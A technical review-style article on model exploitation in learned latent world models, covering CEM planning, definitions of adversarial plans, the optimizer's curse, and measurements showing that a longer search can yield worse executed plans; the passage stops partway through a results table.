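# Model exploitation in learned world models: plans that succeed only in the model's prediction

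## Latent world models, planners and decoders

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions, so a robot or a simulated agent can try out actions in prediction before taking them. Researchers train the model on recordings of past behavior and pair it with a planner, a search procedure that looks for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. A known weakness of this method is model exploitation, in which the planner selects a sequence whose predicted cost is low because of the model's errors. The plan then reaches the goal in the model's prediction but fails when the agent executes it.

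Many recent world models predict latent states instead of images. An encoder, itself a neural network, compresses each observation into a vector, and the model makes all its predictions in terms of these vectors. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, call this family JEPA-WMs and distinguish it from older systems because its training omits image reconstruction, reward prediction and any learned policy. The predictor's only training signal is the difference between the latent state it predicts and the one the encoder produces. They also concede that "planning" is a generous word here, since the search optimizes a sequence of actions with no theoretical guarantee that the result is feasible.

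### From two images to an action

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests a world model of the same name on Wall, a small simulated navigation task built for that purpose. A wall with one door separates two rooms, and the agent has to get from one room to a place in the other. The planner receives an image of the current scene and a goal image showing how the scene should look at the end, but no reward signal.

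The encoder turns both pictures into latent states. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a very large image collection, as its encoder and keeps it frozen. DINOv2 represents a picture as a 14-by-14 grid of patches with 384 numbers for each patch, so a latent state holds about 75,000 numbers.

The predictor takes the current latent state (on several tasks, the last three) and an action, and outputs the next latent state. Zhou and colleagues trained the predictor for the Wall task on 1,920 recorded trajectories of random movement, penalizing the squared difference between its prediction and the encoding of the actual next frame. Each predictor step covers a block of five environment actions, because neighboring frames are so similar that predicting them would teach the network little.

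Evaluating a whole plan requires running the predictor on its own output. It predicts a latent state from the encoded start image and the first block of actions, then another from that prediction and the second block, and so on to the end of the plan. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that errors accumulate over these steps, so predictions for longer plans are less reliable.

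The cost of the plan is the distance between where the predictions end and where the goal image lies:

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_T is the last predicted latent state and z_g is the encoded goal image. In the released checkpoints that Zhang and Li (2026) examined in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, the cost has a second term, with a weight of 0.1, for the agent's own sensed state. With or without this term, C is a distance between vectors that the planner minimizes as a stand-in for getting the agent to the right place.

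The usual way to minimize it is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which despite the name is a simple loop of guessing and narrowing. The released planners for DINO-WM and for Maes and colleagues' model share the same settings, which Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, report. A plan has five blocks of five actions. On Wall an action is a displacement in two dimensions, so the search is for 50 numbers, and it goes like this:

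1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution. At the start the Gaussian carries no information about this problem, and most of the sequences lead nowhere useful.
2. Run the predictor along each sequence, five steps apiece, and compute C at the end.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, which the literature calls the elites, and discard the other 270.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites, so that it centers on their average and spreads about as widely as they do.
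5. Go back to step 1 with the new Gaussian. After 30 iterations, stop and return its mean as the plan.

The planner therefore scores 9,000 sequences to produce one plan. The latent plan consists of the returned actions and the latent states the model predicts for them.

The last step of the loop uses the mean of the elites, which, as Zhang and Li note, is not one of the sampled sequences. The planner never scores this mean, and an average of 30 good sequences need not be good. In their runs, executing the mean instead of the best-scored sequence raised the success rate in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to 7 percentage points.

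The method does not fix any of these settings. The JEPA-WM release, for example, plans six blocks ahead and keeps 10 sequences per iteration. The size of the search depends partly on computing time, because people run smaller searches when the model is slow. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for one DINO-WM plan with only 100 sequences and 10 iterations, whereas Maes and colleagues, whose model has far smaller latent states, complete a plan in under a second.

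Two other planners appear often. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a close variant of CEM, weights the sampled sequences by their cost when it updates its distribution, whereas CEM weights all the elites equally. Gradient planning uses no sampling. Because the predictor is differentiable, it can repeatedly adjust a single action sequence in the direction that lowers C. CEM has remained the default for practical reasons. When Zhou and colleagues executed whole plans without correction, CEM solved 80% of the PointMaze problems and 86% of the Push-T problems (both tasks are described below), while gradient descent solved 22% and 28%.

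Finally, the agent executes either the whole plan or only the first few actions, after which it takes a new picture, encodes it and searches again. Control engineers call the second approach model predictive control (MPC) and the repeated search replanning. Replanning gives the agent a chance to recover from a bad plan. Success rates in this literature can reflect quite different amounts of searching and replanning, because the released evaluations set different limits. According to Tian and colleagues, the JEPA-WM evaluation executes one plan per episode and the one for Maes and colleagues' model executes two. The DINO-WM protocol for Wall sets no limit on the number of plans, but it stops each search after 10 iterations instead of 30.

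### Two networks called decoders

The encoder maps images to latent states, the predictor maps latent states to later latent states, and the cost function compares latent states directly, so none of them produces a picture of the future. To see what a model predicts, people train a decoder, a network that converts a latent state into something recognizable, such as an image, a position, or an estimate of whether the goal has been reached.

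Zhou and colleagues call their decoder optional. They trained it separately from the predictor to rebuild recorded frames from their encodings, and the planner does not use it. When they also used the decoder's error to train the predictor, success on Push-T fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Maes and colleagues likewise added an image decoder only after training. Its images of predicted futures show the layout of the scene correctly but lose finer detail, such as the angle of a robot's gripper. They trained small networks called probes to recover positions and angles. On Push-T, the better of their two kinds of probe recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.999 and its angle with 0.990.

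A decoder of this kind is used to display predictions and sometimes to score them. Zhou and colleagues used theirs for both. They compared decoded predictions with the true frames using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look (lower is better). DINO-WM scored 0.007 on Push-T, and the closest competitor scored 0.039. These scores measure the accuracy of predictions along given action sequences, not the quality of any plan found by search.

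An action decoder is a different thing altogether, and the shared name causes confusion. Some planners do not search over actions. They search over codes, where a code is a compact vector or symbol that stands for an action or a stretch of actions, and the action decoder is the learned network that turns the chosen code into commands the agent can carry out. It belongs to the planning system itself, since without it the agent would have nothing to execute. An image decoder could vanish from DINO-WM and the agent would move exactly as before. DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and Maes and colleagues' model all search over actions directly, so they need no action decoder. (Tian and colleagues train a network that estimates which actions lie between two latent states. That is an inverse-dynamics model, and it is neither kind of decoder.)

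### The models and the tasks

Four models account for most of what follows.

- DINO-WM, from Zhou and colleagues, puts a predictor of about 19 million parameters on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder.
- JEPA-WM is the model that Terver and colleagues arrived at by varying DINO-WM's design choices one at a time. The released checkpoints for the simulated tasks here keep DINOv2 and change the predictor and the way actions enter it. Terver and colleagues use the name for the whole family, while later papers mostly mean these checkpoints.
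- LeWM, short for LeWorldModel, is Maes and colleagues' model. It learns encoder and predictor together from pixels, has 15 million parameters in all and compresses a frame to just 192 numbers. A second loss term keeps the encoder from mapping every picture to the same vector, which would make prediction trivially easy and useless.
- V-JEPA 2-AC adds an action-conditioned predictor to a frozen video encoder. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents it as a model for planning on a real robot arm, with replanning.

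The tasks are mostly small, and several are close cousins.

- Wall is the two-room problem above. In the JEPA-WM release the agent succeeds if it ends within 4.5 units of the goal position.
- TwoRoom is a similar problem of getting from one room to another. It comes from Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, who planned on it with MPPI and replanned at every step. LeWM's evaluation includes a version of it.
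- PointMaze asks for forces that drive a ball through a U-shaped maze. The ball has inertia, so an action keeps mattering after it ends.
- Push-T has a round pusher that must shove a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation. The JEPA-WM release also counts where the pusher ends up, and it tolerates an error of 20 degrees in the block's angle.
- Cube is a three-dimensional task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube to a target position.
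- DROID is a dataset. It holds recordings of a real Franka arm that people steered by remote control, in clips of typically three to four seconds, and V-JEPA 2-AC learned from about 62 hours of them.

DROID is the exception because it consists of recordings. Anyone with the code for the simulated tasks can execute a new plan and see where it ends. A DROID clip shows only what the operator did, so testing a different plan requires a robot or a simulator built to resemble one.

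### Three places to judge a plan

Suppose CEM has returned a plan for the Wall problem, with 25 displacements and five predicted latent states. There are three places to check whether the plan is good.

The easiest way to evaluate a plan is inside the model, because this takes no new data and no simulator. One computes the plan's predicted objective value, or decodes the last predicted latent state to see where the agent appears to be. The share of plans that reach the goal by this measure is the imagined success. However, the predictions being checked come from the same predictor that guided the search.

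Another test compares the plan with a recorded trajectory that reached the goal from the same start. It measures the action distance, which is how far the planned actions, or the path they trace, lie from the recorded ones. A related test checks the model alone by feeding it the recorded actions and comparing its predicted frames with the recorded frames. Both are offline evaluation, since nobody executes anything new. Unlike the model, the recording provides a real outcome, but only for the actions that somebody took. If the plan takes a different route across a room and still goes through the door, the recording does not contain its outcome.

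The last component is the environment, where a simulator or a robot executes the actions. Executed success is the share of plans that end at the goal. The agent can follow one plan to the end or run closed-loop, replanning from new observations. These two methods give different success rates for the same model.

Executing a plan also gives a true cost to compare with the predicted one, but the papers define true cost somewhat differently. Tian and colleagues encode the frame that the simulator reaches and compute the planner's objective on it, so their predicted and true costs differ only in whether the final latent state comes from the predictor or from a real frame. Zhang and Li use the physical error divided by the task's tolerance, with no latent states involved, so any value below 1 counts as a success. The difference matters when the encoder is at fault. If it gives similar latent states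 to two scenes in which the agent stands in different places, Tian and colleagues' true cost can be low for a plan that missed, while Zhang and Li's cannot.

Comparing many candidate plans this way requires executing each one from exactly the same starting state. The detailed measurements come from simulated tasks like Wall and Push-T largely because a simulator can restore that state, which is usually not possible with a physical robot.

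## What counts as model exploitation

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from a video game. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of Take Cover, a scenario on the VizDoom game platform in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

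Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and a second to predict the next frame's numbers from the current ones, the agent's action and a running memory of earlier frames. The second network also predicted whether the agent would die in the next frame, so it could replace the real game. They then trained a policy rather than using a planner. The policy was a fixed rule that chose an action from the current frame's 64 numbers and the memory. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted its 1,088 parameters to make the agent survive longer in the learned game.

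In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters in the learned game from ever firing. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads the agent into states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. Their policy could also read the predictor's whole memory, which is like letting a player see the game engine's internal state as well as the screen.

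### Making the model more random

The second network outputs a probability distribution over next latent states, and the learned game draws from it at every step. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
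| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the time limit in the learned game but did no better than random play in the real game. At 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the learned one, because the added randomness had made the learned game harder. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the agent learned less from it, and its real score fell to just above the passing mark.

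The top row has the widest gap, but its cause is not the fireball trick. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fire whatever the agent does, because the predictor gets stuck in one kind of future, in which no fireballs form. Almost any policy therefore gets a perfect score. Both faults produce a high score in the model and a low one in reality, but only the fireball trick required the agent to find and use an error. Whether the other fault also counts as exploitation depends on the definition.

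### Adversarial and genuine plans

The simplest definition applies to a single plan. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but misses the goal when executed, and genuine if it reaches the goal when executed. They took the term "adversarial" from research on image classifiers, where an adversarial example is an input optimized until the classifier gives a confident wrong answer. Their example is a mosaic of colored blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99.

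A plan is genuine if it reaches the goal, whatever the model predicted, and adversarial if it misses the goal when the model predicted it would succeed. A plan that fails as the model predicted is neither.

Applying the definition requires knowing when a model "predicts that a plan reaches the goal". A latent world model only outputs a cost, so someone has to set a threshold or rely on a decoder. Tian and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing plans for the same task. If an early iteration of the search produced a plan that works and the final plan fails, the search has replaced a working plan with one that the model scores better. They count how often this happens to get a planner's adversarial rate.

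On Wall, the two-room navigation task, the adversarial plans exploit an error that the model learned from the released training data. In that data, one unit of action moves the agent two units in the recorded frames but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in the agent's position. The adversarial plans use actions that are too large, which look right in the prediction but carry the agent too far in the simulator.

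An action sequence can be adversarial under this definition even if no search produced it, since random sampling will occasionally draw one that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Model exploitation in the usual sense also involves an optimizer that selects such plans because the model overrates them. A single failed plan is not enough to show this selection, so the comparison between iterations is useful.

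### A definition based on ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation for pairs of policies. Write T for the real environment's transition probabilities, M for the learned model's, and J for the expected return, which is the average total reward a policy collects when later rewards count for less. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

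J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π)

In words, π is the better policy in reality, but π′ looks better in the model. The definition depends only on the order of the policies, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable, however large the amount.

The definition separates the two faults in the VizDoom experiment. The fireball trick counts as exploitation because it scores well in the learned game, while actually dodging the fireballs works better in the real one. The game in which monsters never fire gives almost every policy the same value. If the values were exactly equal, no policy would look better than another, so there would be no reversal. Such a model, which the paper calls trivial, is useless for choosing a policy but can't be exploited.

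A wrong model can also be harmless if it ranks all policies in the same order as the real environment, in which case the paper calls the two equivalent. The main result applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, roughly a policy together with all slight changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, does not prevent this, because those sets also contain open subsets.

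The proof treats the real and predicted values as two functions on the space of policies. Suppose that at some policy there is a direction in which the real value rises and the predicted value falls. Then the model misorders two nearby policies, one a small step in that direction and the other a small step in the opposite direction. If no such direction exists anywhere in the open subset, the two values always rise in the same directions there. Because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to the whole space, so the two models must be equivalent.

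This result is a limited guide to planners like CEM. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas latent world models work with continuous ones, and the paper leaves the continuous case to future work. It also shows only that a misordered pair of policies exists. The difference between the two may be tiny, and an optimizer may never find them.

### How far ahead a slightly wrong model is safe

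Exploitation becomes avoidable if one ignores small reversals. The same paper calls a model ε-exploitable if two policies are in the wrong order and differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Each further step multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The model's error δ is the largest gap between the real and predicted probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions.

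For example, suppose δ = 0.01, so the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most one percentage point. If reversals worth up to one step's full reward are acceptable (ε = 1), H is 11 steps. If only reversals worth up to a tenth of that are acceptable (ε = 0.1), H falls to about 3.7 steps. The bound is tight, because some pairs of models become ε-exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds it.

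The formula makes precise the common advice to plan less far ahead with a worse model. But it is hard to apply to a learned model, because δ is a worst case over every state and action, and we can't use recordings to directly measure the ones they don't contain. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) accept that exploitation is essentially unavoidable but argue that in practice it concentrates where there is little training data. The Wall model only partly fits this description, since its error comes from wrong labels throughout the data.

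### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent optimizes a proxy for the reward its designers intended and finds behavior that scores well on the proxy but badly on the intended reward. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave an ordinal definition of this that compares two reward functions in a fixed environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts their definition to compare two transition models under a fixed reward.

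Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. For the misordered pair of policies, π and π′, we can define a proxy reward for each action in each state as how often π′ takes that action there in the real environment minus how often π does, giving later visits less weight. This proxy rewards whatever π′ does more often than π, so π′ scores higher on it, while π still scores higher on the real reward. The two reward functions therefore rank the pair in opposite orders in the real environment, with no learned model involved.

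Not all reward hacking can result from errors in a transition model. Suppose the real reward function rewards pressing button 1 in every state, while the proxy rewards pressing button 2. The two functions rank the policies "always press 1" and "always press 2" in opposite orders, which is reward hacking. No error in a transition model can produce this reversal, because the value of each policy depends only on which button the agent presses, not on what happens next.

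The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Under mild conditions, there is always an informative proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the real reward without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equally good. The paper shows that the same conditions do not guarantee a transition model that does the same.

The conversion builds its proxy reward from a pair that somebody has already found, so it does not help anyone find or fix the error. Treating the two problems as one can make things worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a maze in which one predicted path reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall, and another takes seven steps without doing so. A person asked which path is better at the task may pick the shortcut, which reinforces the model's error, but may pick the longer path if asked which is more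 realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore use judgments of realism to correct the model.

### Errors that do not amount to exploitation

Prediction error becomes exploitation only when it changes which plan or policy ranks highest, so a model can be wrong and still lead to the right choice of policy. The learned VizDoom game could not keep track of the number of monsters, yet the agent trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 survived well in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a small example with three states by mixing the real transition probabilities with 30% pure chance. Nearly all of this model's predictions are wrong, but it still correctly ranks a family of policies that differ in a single number.

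Compounding error is the drift that builds up when a predictor runs on its own output. It affects any long action sequence, including a recorded one that no search selected, whereas exploitation depends on selection and can occur in a single step. The two often occur together, since longer rollouts give a planner more errors to choose from, but compounding error does not always spoil the model's ranking of action sequences. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested predictors on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. One predictor, trained on rollouts of only five steps, still ranked an expert's actions above most moderately altered copies of them when it predicted thirty steps ahead. Such copies are an easier test than a planner, because a planner's search favors sequences that the model overrates.

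Third, the search may fail to find a good plan. The predicted cost then stays high, which reveals the failure, and a larger search may fix it. An adversarial plan has a low predicted cost, and more searching can make the problem worse. Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether the search was too weak by giving CEM ten times as many candidates on three tasks where it had failed. It succeeded in 0 of 60 episodes with either number of candidates, so a shortage of candidates probably didn't cause the failures.

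### Failure with a perfect model

A planner can also fail because its cost function wrongly scores outcomes that the model predicts correctly. Alrasheed and colleagues isolated this case by replacing the learned model with the simulator. At each decision they saved the simulator's full state, ran a candidate action sequence, restored the state and ran the next one. The planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM) with 100 candidates, 10 elites and 3 iterations. It planned five control steps ahead, executed the first and then replanned. The cost of a sequence was its smallest distance, at any point in the five steps, to a target state from an expert's demonstration. That distance was measured using the positions of the robot's hand and the object, and the opening of the gripper.

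The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes across sixteen tasks when the target was five steps ahead in the demonstration, and in 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. It succeeded with only the nearer target in 165 episodes and with only the farther target in none.

Predictions and outcomes came from the same simulator, so there was no model error to exploit. Any plan that reached the target in prediction would also reach it when executed, so no plan could be adversarial. Ordinal reversal was also impossible, because J_T and J_M are identical when the model is the environment.

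The problem was the cost function, which measured distance to the target. A robot arm sometimes has to move away from its target first, for example to position its gripper before grasping an object, and this temporarily raises the cost. When the target is twenty steps away, good and bad action sequences also tend to end at similar distances from it if the planner searches only five steps ahead. On eight of the tasks, planning twenty steps ahead raised success from 4% to 46% with the same amount of computation, still using the real simulator as the model.

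With targets twenty steps away, planning with the learned model succeeded in 40% of episodes, almost the same rate as planning with the simulator, whose predictions are perfect. The comparison is not exact, because the learned model's planner measured distance between latent states while the simulator's planner used physical positions. But it does show that a low success rate is not in itself evidence of exploitation. This failure is closer to reward hacking, since the dynamics are right and the planner optimizes a poor proxy for success. With a latent planner, scoring the observed outcome instead of the predicted one helps to distinguish reward hacking from model exploitation.

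### A lucky success and an unlucky failure

Some cases are hard to classify even with exact definitions. Suppose a planner on Wall finds a plan whose predicted path cuts through the wall just beside the door and ends at the goal. In the simulator, each action moves the agent farther than predicted, so the agent reaches the wall at the door, goes through and stops close enough to the goal to count as a success. The plan worked by luck even though the model was wrong about the path.

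Under the plan-level definition, this plan is genuine because only the execution matters. It also falls outside Bhamidipaty and colleagues' informal description, in which a policy uses inaccurate transitions to obtain artificially high predicted returns. The transition through the wall is inaccurate, but the predicted return is not artificially high, because the plan succeeds when executed.

To apply the ordinal definition, we can treat the plan as a policy that takes the same actions whatever it observes, but the verdict then depends on the reward. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, no other plan is really better than this successful plan, so the model cannot have ranked it too high. If the reward also depends on how close to the goal the agent stops, the model may have ranked a better plan lower, which would make it exploitable even though both plans succeed. In either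 case, a success rate does not reveal the model's error, and the next plan that relies on that error may fail.

If the environment is partly random, a single execution is not enough to classify a plan. Suppose a plan reaches the goal in 90% of executions and no other plan does better, but it fails the one time somebody tries it. If the model predicted success, the plan is adversarial by the plan-level definition, although it would probably count as genuine on the next attempt. An evaluator would have to repeat the plan and report a rate. The ordinal definition already averages over chance, so one unlucky failure does not change the classification.

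Chance does lead to exploitation in the ordinal sense when a model leaves it out and therefore ranks plans wrongly. Suppose there is also a shortcut that works 60% of the time, and that arriving sooner earns slightly more reward. A model that predicts only one outcome for each action may predict that both routes reach the goal and rank the shortcut first because it is faster. Choosing the shortcut is then a mistake caused by the model, even when the shortcut works. Under the plan-level definition, each successful run would count as genuine.

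## Why searching against a model inflates its apparent accuracy

Real quality and model errors in a plan's favor both improve its predicted score. A planner that picks the best-scoring plan selects for both. A model can therefore be right on average about the plans it scores and still greatly overestimate the quality of the one plan the search returns.

### How choosing the minimum selects for error

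Write C_i for the true cost of candidate i and e_i for the model's error on it, so that the predicted cost is

Ĉ_i = C_i + e_i

The planner compares n candidates and returns the one with the smallest Ĉ_i. Suppose the true costs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_C². Suppose also that the errors are independent of the true costs and are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_e². This model is unbiased because its overestimates and underestimates balance out over all candidates.

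The predicted costs then have a standard deviation of s = √(σ_C² + σ_e²). Let m_n be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the smallest of n predicted costs lies on average m_n standard deviations below the mean:

E[predicted cost of the chosen plan] = μ − m_n · s

Only part of this advantage is real. When a predicted cost lies some distance below the mean, the best guess is that the true cost and the error contributed to that distance in proportion to their variances. The true cost accounts for a share σ_C²/s² and the error for the rest, so

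E[true cost of the chosen plan] = μ − m_n · σ_C²/s

E[true cost − predicted cost] = m_n · σ_e²/s

The last line is the gap between what the model predicts for the chosen plan and what the plan achieves. This gap is zero for a perfect model and grows with the number of candidates for any other model.

For example, suppose μ is 0 and both variances are 1. A plan with a negative cost is then better than average.

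| Candidates | m_n | Predicted cost | True cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 2.88 | −4.1 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

When the true costs and the model's errors have equal variance, error accounts for half of the predicted advantage whether the search covers 10 candidates or 300. Going from 10 to 300 nearly doubles the gap between predicted and true cost, but the chosen plan's true cost also improves, from 1.1 below average to 2.0 below. In this case, a larger search helps in choosing a plan but makes the predicted cost a less accurate forecast.

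### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an organization estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. With ten options the figure is 1.54, the same m_10 as in the table above. Because the options are equally good, the chosen option's whole apparent advantage is estimation error.

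The general result needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Translated into costs, let k be the candidate the planner chooses and b the one that is really best. Then

C_k − Ĉ_k ≥ C_b − Ĉ_k ≥ C_b − Ĉ_b

The first step holds because no candidate has a lower true cost than b, and the second because no candidate has a lower predicted cost than k. If the model is unbiased for each candidate, the right-hand side averages zero, so the gap on the left averages zero or more. This average is over the errors the model might have made. A trained network has one fixed set of errors, which may be biased in either direction, so the theorem gives a reason to expect optimism but doesn't guarantee it for a particular model.

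The effect is largest when the options are about equally good. Smith and Winkler spaced the true values of three options evenly and varied the spacing, later correcting their first published figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When it is three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

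Errors that all options share do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an overestimated option. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen one is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero. For a planner, an error that lowers every candidate's predicted cost equally makes the model optimistic but leaves the ranking unchanged.

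### When a larger search finds a worse plan

The example with normally distributed errors cannot explain why searching longer would produce a worse plan. That happens only if some errors are much larger than the rest.

Suppose the model predicts the true costs of 999 in 1,000 candidates exactly, and those costs follow the same normal distribution as before. The remaining one in 1,000 has a true cost of 0, the average, but the model predicts a lower cost for it than for any ordinary candidate. The planner will choose one of these mispredicted candidates whenever its sample of n candidates contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

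| Candidates | Chance of meeting a bad one | Average true cost of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | −1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | −2.3 |
| 300 | 26% | −2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.2 |
| 9,000 | 99.99% | 0.0 |

At first, adding candidates helps because the best ordinary plan keeps improving. Somewhat above 100 candidates, the risk of including a bad one outweighs that improvement, and with 9,000 the planner does no better than choosing at random. The predicted cost of the chosen plan never rises as candidates are added. On randomly drawn plans, this model would look far more accurate than the one in the first example, since it is exactly right 99.9% of the time.

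Both examples assume that the planner draws its candidates independently from one fixed distribution. CEM does this only in its first iteration. After that, it samples around the previous iteration's elites, so its 9,000 candidates are far from independent.

Averaging over elites can reduce or amplify the effect of model errors. A single mispredicted sequence among 30 elites has a weight of only 1/30 in the next mean, so CEM may move past an isolated error that would mislead a planner that keeps only the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. But if the model underestimates the cost of a whole region of similar plans, several of them can become elites together. The next iteration then draws more candidates from that region, and their share can grow with each iteration.

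As the distribution narrows, the candidates' true costs also move closer together, which makes the curse worse, but their errors become more similar, which makes it milder. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't assume any independence. It shows that the chosen candidate's true cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the pool. Whether CEM ends up with worse plans therefore depends on how the errors vary among the candidates it is comparing at the time, which has to be measured.

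### Early measurements on simulated robots

Researchers saw the effect in models that predict positions and velocities before anyone measured it in latent world models. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model, and argued that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to find plans that exploit the model's errors.

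One example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. Researchers trained a network on about half a million steps of the reactor's operation, then used 10,000 steps of gradient optimization to plan a quick increase in production. The plan switched the valves abruptly. In the simulator, the reactor departed from the predicted course and exceeded its pressure limit.

They also compared gradient optimization and CEM on two tasks, using a model of each task. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole with a single control, neither optimizer exploited the model. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints, gradient optimization exploited the model easily, and CEM exploited it less but still noticeably. Tian and colleagues describe one case from this comparison in which the true return fell over the planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high. Boney and colleagues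 add that replanning can make the problem worse, because each new search starts from the previous solution and the iterations accumulate.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) compared the reward a planner predicted with the reward it obtained on five simulated tasks. The planner was based on CEM and replanned continually. It often overestimated the reward with learned models but rarely did when it used the simulator itself as its model, which is consistent with the zero gap that the formula gives for a perfect model.

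The overestimation varied between tasks. On the humanoid, a simulated human body that has to stand up, the predicted reward was too high at nearly every time step, and the plans had the body floating in midair. On the other four tasks, the most common difference between predicted and actual reward was zero, and the planner obtained only slightly less reward than when it used the simulator as its model.

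In one of those four tasks, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The model predicted the collisions between ball and cup when given ordinary action sequences, but the planner found a sequence for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. The planner drew 200 candidates per decision and ran a single iteration, so exploitation does not require a long search.

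### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues tested whether a longer search produces worse plans. They used the released DINO-WM model on 148 problems from Wall, and the released LeWM model on 200 problems each from Cube and TwoRoom. They ran CEM for its usual 30 iterations.

After each iteration, they took the plan that CEM would return if it stopped there and executed it in the simulator from the initial state, without replanning. They recorded whether the plan reached the goal, along with its predicted and true costs. Each problem therefore gives a series of 30 plans from one search.

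On Wall, success rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations and then fell to 0.39 after 30. Extending the search to 60 iterations lowered it to 0.28. The median predicted cost kept falling through iteration 30, but the median true cost began to rise after iteration 11, so the predicted cost alone would not have revealed the decline.

Success declined much less on the other two tasks, from a best value of 0.68 to a final 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. With 200 problems per task, these are net losses of about eight and six problems. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks, so most of that fall did not reflect a better outcome, even where the search did little harm.

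On Wall, doubling the iterations hurt, but tripling the candidates did not. Three times as many candidates in each of 30 iterations gave 0.45 on Wall (compared with 0.39), 0.59 on Cube and 0.76 on TwoRoom, with no significant gain on any of them. This fits the idea that repeated refitting carries CEM into a region the model mispredicts, since bad luck in sampling should have become more likely with more candidates.

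### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues then extended the test to other combinations, some of which used MPPI as the planner. For each combination, they counted the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved. The adversarial rate is the fraction of these problems that the final plan failed to solve.

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
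|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
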